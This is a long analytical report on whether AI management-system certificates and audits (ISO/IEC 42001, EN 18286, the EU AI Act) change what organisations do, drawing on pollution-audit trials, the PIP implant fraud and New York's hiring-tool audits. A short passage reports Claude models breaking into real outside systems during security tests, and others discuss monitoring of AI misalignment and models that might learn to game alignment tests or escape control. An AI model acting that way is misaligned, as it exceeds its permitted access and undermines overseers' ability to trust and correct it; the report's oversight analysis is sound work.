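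Between visits, the company must tell the certification body "without delay" about anything that may affect its management system's ability to meet the standard. The examples in ISO/IEC 17021-1 are changes of ownership, key managers, sites and scope, and major changes to the management system and its processes. They don't include a new version of an AI system, so the hiring company could retrain its ranking component four times between visits, and probably add web search too, without a clear duty to report either change. ISO/IEC 42006 does require the certification body to adapt its surveillance to the risks of the client's AI systems and to justify its programme, so a diligent body could ask for notice of such changes or visit more often. The certification body can also audit at short notice in response to changes or complaints.

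### What AI developers' certificates cover

Several large AI developers hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, with quite different scopes. According to OpenAI's web page *Security & privacy*, the company's management system covers the AI products and models that it offers to consumers and businesses. The page lists OpenAI's roles as producer and provider, so the scope covers making AI systems and supplying them. The page doesn't mention OpenAI's own use of AI, for example to screen its job applicants, and it doesn't name any products. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) shows which security and privacy audits apply to each product, but has no column for ISO/IEC 42001.

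AWS, Amazon's cloud division, takes the opposite approach. Its certificate, announced in November 2024, specifically names Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. Google lists Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app. Microsoft lists Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat. It also offers customers the audit report along with the certificate, which is more useful than the certificate alone.

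The scope of Anthropic's certificate is harder to establish from its public statements. Its announcement (Anthropic, 2025) names the certification body, Schellman, and the body that accredited Schellman, but not the products or activities covered. An Anthropic help page on commercial products lists the certificate, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives a date but no scope. Anyone can ask Schellman for the scope, which a certification body must normally disclose on request.

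A smaller firm's certificate shows how wide a scope can be. A-LIGN (2025) certified Automation Anywhere, which sells business automation software, for "All AI based automation software products, service platforms and solutions" delivered to its customers. The scope expressly includes the firm's own models, language models from outside suppliers and products that use AI agents. An agent launched the month after the audit would seem to fall within "all", although no auditor has seen how the firm developed it. If a certificate lists services by name instead, adding a new service requires an extension of scope and a review by the certification body. But a listed service can still change under the same name. For example, Bedrock gives customers access to models from several developers, and AWS can add a model without changing the name on the certificate.

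AWS reported that its first surveillance audit, in November 2025, ended with no findings. That is a good result for the records and activities the auditors examined, but it isn't evidence that there was nothing to find, for the same reasons that apply to the 200 change records.

### A process, not a safe system

Companies tend to describe their certificates generously. Anthropic's announcement includes "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" among the key elements of its certified framework. An auditor can confirm that a company has procedures for such testing and follows them, but showing that the systems behave as intended also depends on what the tests cover and what they find. AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs* stays closer to what an audit can support, saying that an outside body has confirmed that the company takes "proactive steps" to deal with the risks and opportunities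 of AI.

The certification rules limit what a certificate can be taken to prove. Every ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. A note in ISO/IEC 17021-1 says that a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit". Certification bodies must carry insurance against damage from a client's failure to follow ISO/IEC 42001, but NABCB's text of the rule specifies that this is not product liability.

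*CEDAR-42001* examines the gap between a good audit and a well-controlled system. It breaks the standard's main clauses into 159 audit questions, and adds a diagnosis to the auditor's finding on each one. The assessor records which part of the system the finding concerns, such as perception, decision-making or human supervision, and scores the practice from 0 to 4 on five qualities, including monitoring and improvement. Fixed rules then set a target, which is higher when the possible harm is greater, and recommend an action.

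Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, who developed the method, tried it on a fictional mobile-robot maker. The company had sound emergency stops, but it didn't monitor its AI models in service and had excluded from scope the network that carried stop commands. It conformed on 143 of the 159 questions (90%). Of those answers, only 49 (34%) reached what the researchers call high assurance, which requires good average scores for monitoring, improvement and coordination across the system. Under other reasonable thresholds, the share ranged from 22% to 46%.

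These percentages don't measure how real companies perform, because the researchers wrote the evidence, chose the thresholds and did the scoring. The company had seven major nonconformities, so it would not have received a certificate until it had corrected them. The split of questions is more informative, with 127 of the 159 about governance and only 32 about a particular part of the robots or their supervision. Most of the standard is about the organisation, so an auditor who works through the standard spends most of the time on that.

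The researchers also applied the method to a real accident in October 2023, when another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco. The robotaxi stopped, then pulled over as programmed while the pedestrian was still underneath. Remote staff could not intervene in time, and investigators later criticised Cruise's communication and incident reporting.

Using public records, the researchers could answer only 51 of the 159 questions, and 50 of the answers were nonconformities. One major nonconformity concerned communication and disclosure, and another concerned the decision to move the car after a collision. An ordinary audit would list both as major nonconformities in a management system, but the extra diagnosis shows that they need different remedies. The first calls for clearer duties to inform regulators, and the second calls for engineers to change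 and test the control software so that the car stays still.

This is a useful way to sort known failures, but it is weak evidence that an audit would have prevented the accident. The researchers knew what had gone wrong before they began, and accident reports seldom describe what a company did well. To find the dangerous manoeuvre beforehand, an auditor would have had to ask what the car does when someone is trapped beneath it, and insist on a test. *CEDAR-42001* doesn't supply that test either. It bases its diagnosis on audit evidence, and its developers present it as a guide to where technical testing should follow.

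### The case for certificates

Even so, a certificate gives an employer choosing a hiring assistant several things that a supplier's promise doesn't. One is that someone at the supplier is accountable. A manager has approved the risk treatment plan and accepted the remaining risk, and an auditor can ask that manager to explain those decisions. If the assistant later turns out to disadvantage older applicants, the supplier can't easily claim that nobody was responsible.

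Another is a trail of records that people outside the company can follow. The certification body must keep its records on a client for the current certification cycle plus one full cycle. The decision-makers who review the audit can check them, as can an accreditation body that later examines the certification body's work. Most of the records are confidential, so the employer will rarely see them. But a supplier that invents a test result has to keep its account consistent for several years, under review by several groups of professionals. Outsiders can also complain, and if a rejected applicant reports a certified supplier, the certification body must consider whether the supplier's management system is working and may make an unannounced visit.

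Finally, someone other than the supplier can take the approval away. A certification body must suspend a certificate if the supplier's management system seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements, or if the supplier refuses the scheduled audits. Most suspensions last no more than six months. If the supplier still hasn't solved the problem, the certification body withdraws the certificate or removes the failing part from its scope, and the supplier must change its advertising to match. How often this threat changes what companies do is an empirical question. A supplier that loses its certificate can still sell the assistant unless a law or a customer's contract prevents it.

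## Do certificates and audits change what organisations do?

Certified firms tend to do better than uncertified ones on several measures, though part of that gap would exist without the certificate. The best evidence that auditing can change conduct comes from a trial with pollution auditors in India, in which researchers stopped plants from choosing their own auditors.

Researchers have not yet established whether ISO/IEC 42001 certification changes what organisations do. The standard is so new that even a company certified in early 2024 has yet to reach its first renewal. To measure an effect, researchers would need results from before and after certification, both for certified firms and for similar firms without a certificate. Until someone collects those results, most of the evidence has to come from older standards and from factories.

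### Better firms, or firms that got better?

Suppose an employer compares suppliers of hiring assistants. Among certified suppliers, the average gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates is 2 percentage points, and among uncertified ones it is 5. That difference has two parts:

observed difference = effect of certifying + difference that would have existed anyway

If certified suppliers would have differed from uncertified ones by 2.5 points even without certifying, the certificate accounts for only half a point of the three-point gap. The other 2.5 points come from selection, because careful firms were more likely to certify. Researchers have to estimate that figure, since nobody can observe how the certified suppliers would have done without the certificate.

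*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) used matching to study ISO 9001. Levine and Toffel used firms' records to estimate how likely each firm was to adopt the standard in a given year, then compared adopters with non-adopters that had seemed about as likely to adopt. Adoption was rare, at about six cases per thousand yearly observations in the paper's appendix, so comparing adopters with the average firm would have been misleading.

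In a 2008 working paper, Levine and Toffel compared adopters of the ISO 9001 quality-management standard with non-adopters in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 California companies. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business afterwards. Among the survivors, adopters had faster growth in sales, employment, payroll and average earnings. Injury rates fell slightly among adopters, but total injury costs did not.

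The growth figures may understate the adopters' advantage, because more of the weak non-adopters had dropped out of the comparison. But matching accounts only for differences that appear in the records. A new owner's plan to expand, for example, might lead a firm to seek ISO 9001, and the firm would probably have grown without it. Sales are also an awkward measure of whether a quality system works, because some customers buy only from certified suppliers. A firm can therefore win orders with its certificate without changing its product.

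Research on ISO 14001, the environmental counterpart of ISO 9001, addresses the question more directly because it measures pollution. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with weak swords*, studied over 3,000 American facilities that count as major sources under the Clean Air Act. Certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones, even though the standard's monitoring and sanctions are weak (the "weak sword" of the title). Their *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* analysed about 3,700 facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved compliance with government regulations.

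These results are encouraging, but a regulator already had legal powers over the facilities. The results show what a certificate may add to government enforcement, but provide little evidence of what it would do alone.

Researchers disagree about the effects of certification. *Which types of environmental management systems are related to greater environmental improvements* contrasts favourable findings with less optimistic work by Dahlström and colleagues and by King, Lenox and Terlaak. Differences in method may explain some of the disagreement. Another possible explanation is that certified organisations put in very different levels of effort.

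### Certified on paper

American holders of ISO 14001 certificates implement the standard in very different ways, and these differences affect their environmental results. An average across all holders therefore combines plants that reorganised their work with plants that mainly wrote procedures.

Christmann and Taylor (2006) surveyed firms in China with ISO 9000 certificates and found that whether a firm did more than the minimum depended largely on what its customers wanted, how closely they checked and whether they were likely to punish failures. Likewise, if employers ask a supplier of hiring software only whether it has a certificate, the supplier gains little commercially by following its procedures between audits.

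In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) examined American plants under the Clean Air Act that had promised to police their own compliance. Plants were more likely to keep the promise when regulators heavily inspected both them and their competitors. Plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep it. This suggests that voluntary certification may not reform the worst firms, since they are the most likely to treat it as a formality.

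### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A company seeking an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate chooses and pays its certification body. The certification body must follow independence rules, but it also wants the client to come back. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested the effect of changing this kind of arrangement in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

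Gujarat, India, had required yearly pollution audits of certain industrial plants since 1996. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and reported to the state regulator. On paper, the scheme had respectable safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose the right to work as auditors.

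Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements they reported.

The researchers worked with the regulator and took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly put about half under a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

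- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the engineers' earned more, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

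Near the end of the second year, engineers also made unannounced checks at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for dust in chimney gases, and that 73% of the plants were between 75% and 100% of the limit. The engineers found 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

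Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants they had been assigned to than at plants that had hired them. So the improvement did not come merely from attracting more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued, as auditors still put 39% of dust readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the engineers' measurements.

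About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the fall was in water pollution. The change in air pollution was small and could have been chance. The share of readings within the limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could also have been chance. The rise was small because the cuts came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the trial, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants.

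A few extreme readings also affect the estimated size of the fall. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate dropped to 0.11 standard deviations. They had reason to think the extreme readings were real, because the plants that produced them had long records of violations. The fall itself is therefore fairly certain, though its exact size is unclear.

The trial also can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because treated plants got all four together. Duflo and colleagues found that reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped, but this comparison was over time rather than between randomly chosen groups. They argue that the changes depend on each other. For instance, a higher fee without checks would leave a plant free to bribe its auditor.

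ISO/IEC 42001 audits have no real equivalent of the engineers' visits, since not even the accreditation body reruns the client's bias tests. If an independent laboratory retested each release of the hiring assistant with a probability of 20%, the chance that it would retest at least one of the 12 releases in a three-year certificate would be 1 − 0.8¹² ≈ 93%. Any particular bad release would still have an 80% chance of going unchecked. As in Gujarat, the checks would serve mainly to make a false result risky to report, rather than to catch every one.

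Audit findings vary with who does the audit as well as who pays for it. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply global brands. Auditors recorded fewer violations when they had visited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, when the team was all male, and when the factory paid for the audit. The study was observational, so some of these patterns could reflect real differences between factories. Still, they are a reason to be wary when a certification body sends the same auditor to a client every year, even if everyone is acting in good faith.

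### The PIP breast implants

Auditors can also fail when the client deceives them. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants around the world until 2010. European law required a notified body, an assessor designated by a member state, to approve and monitor the company's quality system. PIP chose the German firm TÜV Rheinland.

PIP had approval to fill its implants with medical-grade silicone, but filled many with a cheaper industrial gel. TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, and announced every visit in advance. PIP's founder later admitted telling staff to hide the evidence from TÜV's inspectors. The fraud came out in 2010, when French health inspectors visited the factory after reports that an unusually high number of implants were rupturing.

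The system was in reasonable order on the days the auditors saw it, but they did not test the implants or look through the company's business records. A German patient argued in court that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP wasn't buying the approved silicone. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act if they had evidence that a device might not comply. EU law on medical devices now requires unannounced audits at least once every five years.

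The software equivalent of the hidden silicone could be a product that runs a different version from the one tested. An auditor who reads the bias test for the June release can see that the procedure worked, but not whether employers are using that release. To check that, the auditor would need evidence that the test team didn't prepare, such as logs from the employers' own accounts or invoices from the language model's supplier. Most companies don't commit deliberate fraud as PIP did, but a company can also ship the wrong version by accident, and its paperwork would look just as good.

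### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City has the most direct experience with audits of products like the hiring assistant. Since July 2023, the city has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool.

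The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. In the March test, the hiring assistant shortlisted 20% of men and 18.2% of women, so the ratio for women is 18.2 / 20 = 0.91. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so it would allow an employer to publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although doing so might well break anti-discrimination law.

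The law depends on public disclosure, but employers have disclosed little. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An employer that decides its recruiters have the final say can conclude that it needs no audit. An outsider can't tell this employer from one that has no such tool or one that is ignoring the law.

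Enforcement has not resolved this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for enforcement. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had also received only two complaints about automated hiring tools in two years, which is unsurprising because rejected applicants seldom know that software ranked the applications.

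Both reviews count documents. They show that a duty to commission an audit can produce few visible audits if the company decides whether the duty applies and nobody checks that decision. Neither review compares shortlisting rates before and after the law, so the law's effect on bias is unknown.

### Outside reviews of Anthropic

The developers of the most capable models have begun to let outsiders review their safety claims. Reviewers get access to evidence about particular systems, but the reviews aren't certification, since no standard defines a pass. METR, an American research organisation that evaluates AI models, has published several reviews of Anthropic's claims.

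*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers agreed that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards. Examples in the internal report that Anthropic had left out of the public version led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

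A reader with only the public report would have overestimated the monitoring. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not have corrected this, because a certification body publishes its decision but keeps most of the evidence private. Jurkovic and colleagues published their disagreements. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks. They describe the work as fairly lightweight, and they relied entirely on the internal report, which Anthropic had written.

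METR had much wider access for its next study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that this had happened and describe the kinds of evidence left out. That is better than not disclosing the redactions, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points.

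External reviews seem to affect what companies write. In spring 2026, METR reviewed two successive versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and expected the public version to be updated to resemble the second. The review doesn't establish who prompted the changes. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, found it plausible that Anthropic's models as of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its expectations of future models rather than on current ones, so METR's influence is possible but unproven.

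Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives a clearer example of changed conduct. During security tests, Claude models had broken into real outside systems because a faulty setup connected them to the internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

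Anthropic's staff, not METR, found the fourth incident, because they had to assemble the evidence for someone else. A conventional audit can have the same effect, since a company often finds its own missing records in the week before the auditors arrive. The Anthropic case is one episode, reported by the company itself, but it suggests a plausible way for an audit to do good even when the auditor finds nothing.

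### From factories to AI

The finding about incentives carries over best to AI, because an auditor hired by the AI company it audits is in much the same position as the plants' auditors in Gujarat and also has reason to avoid losing a client. The size of the effect does not carry over. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors or to environmental regulation in other countries, and the false reporting they found was so widespread that it left unusual room for improvement.

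The trial also depended on being able to measure the same thing twice. This is easier for some properties of AI systems than for smoke. If the company has kept the June version of its ranking component, a laboratory can run it on the same 4,000 applications and should get almost the same shortlists. It can't repeat a test if the company kept no copy of the version tested, or if the supplier has since withdrawn the language model that the assistant used.

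For the gravest risks, there may be nothing comparable to measure. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have yet to agree on how to measure the risk that more capable AI systems will resist or escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. Gujarat's accuracy bonus would not work here, because a second team could offer only another opinion. Cotra therefore worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, and wants companies to publish more of their evidence so that researchers can develop the standards these checks would need. That seems right for loss of control, but it is no reason to delay repeat tests of things people can already measure, such as shortlisting rates.

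Someone also has to act on the results. The plants in Gujarat cleaned up because the regulator could shut off their power, whereas employers in New York had much less to fear. Illinois will impose a stronger duty on AI developers. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits of large developers of frontier models, the first American state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Gujarat results suggest checking who selects the auditors and whether anyone repeats their tests.

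## How does the EU AI Act decide that a system may be sold?

For most high-risk AI systems, the provider decides whether the system may be sold. The provider checks it against the AI Act's requirements, signs a declaration that it meets them and adds the CE mark. National authorities can later ask for the evidence and make the provider correct or withdraw the system. Only some biometric systems and AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, need an outside assessor's check before sale.

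None of this is compulsory yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), which amends the Act, moved the start date for hiring, credit scoring and other listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to its preamble, late standards and slow preparation by member states had made compliance harder than expected.

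Systems already on the market on those dates are exempt from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. If a system is meant for public authorities, however, its provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030. A hiring assistant first sold to private employers in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale without an assessment, while a rival launched in January 2028 would need one. This exemption gives companies an incentive to launch early and to describe later changes as minor.

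### The intended purpose

The provider starts by stating the system's intended purpose. This largely determines whether the system counts as high-risk, which people the test data have to represent, and how accurate the system has to be. If the hiring company describes its assistant as a tool for filling office and sales jobs, it has to show that the assistant works for those jobs. An employer that uses the assistant to rank nurses is using it for a purpose nobody has tested.

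Providers therefore have a reason to describe their products narrowly in legal documents and broadly in advertisements. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) are meant to prevent this. Suppose a company sells a general office assistant whose terms of service forbid using it for recruitment, but its sales page shows a manager asking it to choose the best five of 80 CVs. Under the draft, the ban would not keep the product out of the high-risk category, because "merely asserting" that high-risk uses are excluded is not enough when the overall presentation promotes them.

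Saying nothing about recruitment would not help either. If the company presents the assistant as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft treats those uses as part of the assistant's intended purpose, especially when they are feasible and easy to foresee. The company has to describe any limits clearly, concretely and consistently across all its materials.

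The draft also makes it harder for a provider to avoid the rules by dividing a product into parts. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft covers connected and agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. The provider of the hiring assistant could not easily present it as a CV reader, a scoring tool and a calendar, each harmless by itself.

If a company genuinely excludes recruitment everywhere, and an employer then adapts its general assistant to rank applicants, the employer can become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that involves. The Digital Omnibus requires the original provider to help by supplying documentation, known failure modes and technical access for testing. But this duty doesn't apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The employer would then have to assess a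 system it didn't build, possibly without the information it needs. Many personnel departments wouldn't realise they had to do this, and few could do it properly.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation closed on 23 July 2026, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page still presents the text as a draft. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, reports that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026.

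### Which systems are high-risk?

A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. The product test covers AI that is a safety component of a product under certain EU safety laws, or is itself such a product, if those laws require an outside assessment. The use test relies on Annex III of the Act, which lists uses in eight areas:

1. biometrics,
2. critical infrastructure,
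3. education,
4. employment,
5. essential services, such as credit and public benefits,
6. law enforcement,
7. migration and border control, and
8. courts and elections.

The hiring assistant falls under employment, which expressly includes filtering job applications and evaluating candidates.

A system on the list can still be exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for a human assessment. A program that converts CVs into a common format might qualify. The hiring assistant could not, because systems that profile people are never exempt. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate things such as a person's performance at work.

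The provider decides whether the exemption applies. It must write down its reasoning before sale and register the system in an EU database. The original Act also required the database entry to include a short summary of the grounds, but the Digital Omnibus removed that requirement. For most uses, outsiders can therefore see that a provider has exempted its system and which condition it relies on, but not why it thinks the condition applies. This is more than outsiders learn under New York's bias-audit law.

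### The evidence

Once a system counts as high-risk, the provider needs a risk management process for that system under Article 9. It has to

- identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended,
- estimate those risks, including under foreseeable misuse,
- add any risks that appear in data from actual use, and
- reduce them.

The Act also sets an order for reducing risk. The provider must first eliminate or reduce a risk through design, as far as technically feasible. It then adds controls for what it can't eliminate, and gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training. If the hiring company could have removed a bias by retraining the model, it couldn't just tell recruiters in the manual to watch for it.

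ISO/IEC 42001 would let the hiring company raise its three-point limit after a bad test result. Article 9 also prevents this. It requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose, so the provider has to choose its limit before it sees the result. The provider still chooses the number, and Article 9 does not rule out a limit of ten points.

Articles 10 to 15 add requirements on data, documentation, logs, instructions, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider collects its evidence in the technical documentation, which Article 11 requires it to complete before sale and keep up to date. Annex IV specifies the contents. For the hiring assistant, the file would include

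- the intended purpose, the version and how the assistant connects to other software,
- the design choices, the training data and the outside models it relies on,
- test methods and results, with signed and dated reports,
- accuracy for particular groups of applicants,
- the risk management process and any changes during the system's life,
- the standards the company applied, or how it met the requirements without them, and
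- the plan for monitoring the assistant after release.

This file is far more specific than the one for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and the provider keeps it for ten years. Small and medium-sized companies, and companies in the next size category up, may use a simplified form that notified bodies must accept.

Part of the file concerns a language model that the hiring company didn't make. The Digital Omnibus strengthens the rule that the company and its supplier must agree in writing on the information and technical access the company needs. A supplier that breaks this rule can now face a fine. But the law leaves the details to their contract, and a small software company may find it hard to negotiate much access from a large AI developer.

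### The quality management system

Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for complying with the Act. It lists 13 elements, including design control, testing, data management, incident reporting and the division of responsibility among managers and staff. A smaller company can have a smaller system, but it must provide the same level of protection.

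EN 18286:2026 turns this list into a standard that providers can follow. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. On 14 October, the Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal through Implementing Decision 2026/2274. That citation created a legal presumption of conformity, so an authority that doubts a provider's quality system must now start by assuming that a provider following EN 18286 meets the requirements the standard covers.

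The presumption of conformity covers parts of Article 17 and parts of Article 11, on technical documentation. It doesn't cover the accuracy of a ranking or the quality of the data behind it, so a company could follow EN 18286 perfectly and still sell a hiring assistant that fails the Act's requirements on either. The standard is voluntary, but a provider that takes another approach has to explain and defend it.

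CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes a framework for governance, life cycle control and documentation that applies in any sector. Its procedures for handling changes will matter most for adaptive systems. The announcement's claim that the standard "changes everything" is overstated, since the standard is about how a company organises its work. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated on 21 October 2026, notes that the other standards for high-risk systems were still in development.

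EN 18286 resembles ISO/IEC 42001 in requiring policies, responsibilities, records and reviews, but the two differ in whose risks they address. The Commission's Joint Research Centre found that international AI standards deal largely with risks to the organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. This slightly understates the scope of ISO/IEC 42001, which also requires an impact assessment, but the organisation judges the results by its own criteria.

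Under the Act, the company must judge that the remaining risk of harm to applicants is acceptable, and an authority can disagree. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can reuse many of its procedures, but the certificate gives no presumption of conformity with the Act.

### Internal control or a notified body

Once the evidence is complete, the provider goes through one of the conformity assessment procedures in Article 43. The Act sets out two of its own: internal control (Annex VI), in which the provider assesses itself, and the Annex VII procedure, in which a notified body does the assessment.

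| | Internal control (Annex VI) | Notified body (Annex VII) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management system | The provider verifies that it meets Article 17 | The notified body examines and approves it |
| Technical documentation | The provider examines it against the requirements | The notified body examines it, with access to the training and test data where relevant |
| Tests | The provider relies on its own | The notified body can demand more, and runs its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory |
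| Access to the trained model | The provider already has it, except for parts from suppliers | Only on a reasoned request, after other ways of checking have failed |
| After sale | The provider monitors the system | The provider monitors the system, and the notified body audits the quality system periodically and may test again |
| Result | The provider's declaration | A certificate, valid for up to four years for uses in Annex III, and the provider's declaration |

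A notified body has a stronger mandate than an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor, and a clearer duty to test than TÜV Rheinland had in the breast-implant case. But what counts as "unsatisfactory" is a matter of judgement, and the provider still chooses and pays its notified body.

Article 43 requires internal control, in which the provider assesses its own system, for systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, including the hiring assistant. The provider of a biometric system, in point 1, can choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards for the requirements on the system itself. If those standards don't exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, a notified body must assess the system. The market surveillance authority acts as the notified body when police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions will use the biometric system.

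If the rules took effect today, every provider of a high-risk biometric system would need outside assessment, because the only standard published so far concerns the quality system. Once the remaining standards are published, a provider that applies them in full will be able to assess its own system, which could reduce the amount of independent checking.

For AI in regulated products, manufacturers follow the procedure in the product's own law, with the AI Act's requirements added. The Digital Omnibus made an assessment of the quality management system an explicit part of that procedure. It also confirmed that manufacturers whose product law lets them avoid an outside assessor can still do so if they have applied harmonised standards covering all the AI requirements. It moved machinery to a group of products that most of the Act doesn't cover directly.

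After a successful assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, which names the system and states that the provider takes sole responsibility for the declaration. The provider then adds the CE mark, in digital form if the product is only software. For most uses in Annex III, it also has to register itself and the system in the EU database. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number appears with the mark. The hiring assistant's CE mark would have no number, and an employer might not realise this means the provider assessed the system itself.

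### Can providers be trusted to assess themselves?

Under internal control, the company that profits from the sale defines the system's intended purpose, chooses the thresholds, runs the tests and decides whether the results are good enough. Nobody else has to read the technical documentation before the system is used on applicants. The company has an even more direct interest in the result than the auditors in Gujarat, who depended on the plants for their fees.

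EU legislators knew this and chose self-assessment mainly for practical reasons. The preamble to the original Act refers to product certifiers' limited experience with such risks and describes the limit on outside assessment as suited to an initial phase. Notified bodies that know how to check a boiler may know little about discrimination in hiring. If the EU had required them to approve every listed system, providers could have waited months for an assessor who understood the product less well than they did. Updates that reduced bias would also have had to wait whenever they needed a new assessment.

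Self-assessment also keeps responsibility with the hiring company, which can't answer a complaint by pointing to an outside certificate. Market surveillance authorities can demand the company's documentation and data. They can also demand its source code if they have tried other ways to check compliance and found them insufficient.

How much this deters depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose the hiring company has a turnover of €20 million. The maximum fine for breaking a provider's main obligations is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and for a company of this size the lower figure applies, which is

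0.03 × €20 million = €600,000.

If proper bias testing costs €60,000 a year and the company cares only about fines, skipping the tests saves money unless the yearly chance of the maximum fine of €600,000 exceeds 10% (60,000 / 600,000). Few authorities will inspect as many as one provider in ten each year, and most fines will be below the maximum. An order to withdraw the assistant would cost the company far more and is probably the stronger threat, but an authority still has to notice a problem before it can issue one.

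Emotion recognition systems are harder to self-assess. The Act bans systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission interprets workplaces to include recruitment. The hiring company therefore couldn't add a feature that scores applicants' enthusiasm from a video interview. A shop could still buy a system that measures its customers' moods, but the system would count as high-risk under the biometrics heading.

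The provider of an emotion recognition system might report 90% accuracy on 10,000 photographs. Calculating this requires a correct answer for each photograph, which usually comes from people who looked at the face and chose a label. The test then measures how often the system agrees with those people, not how often it identifies what the person in the photograph felt. The Act's preamble raises serious concerns about the scientific basis of these systems, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. A provider could therefore set its threshold in advance, test honestly, complete every part of the file and still certify a system that doesn't work as described.

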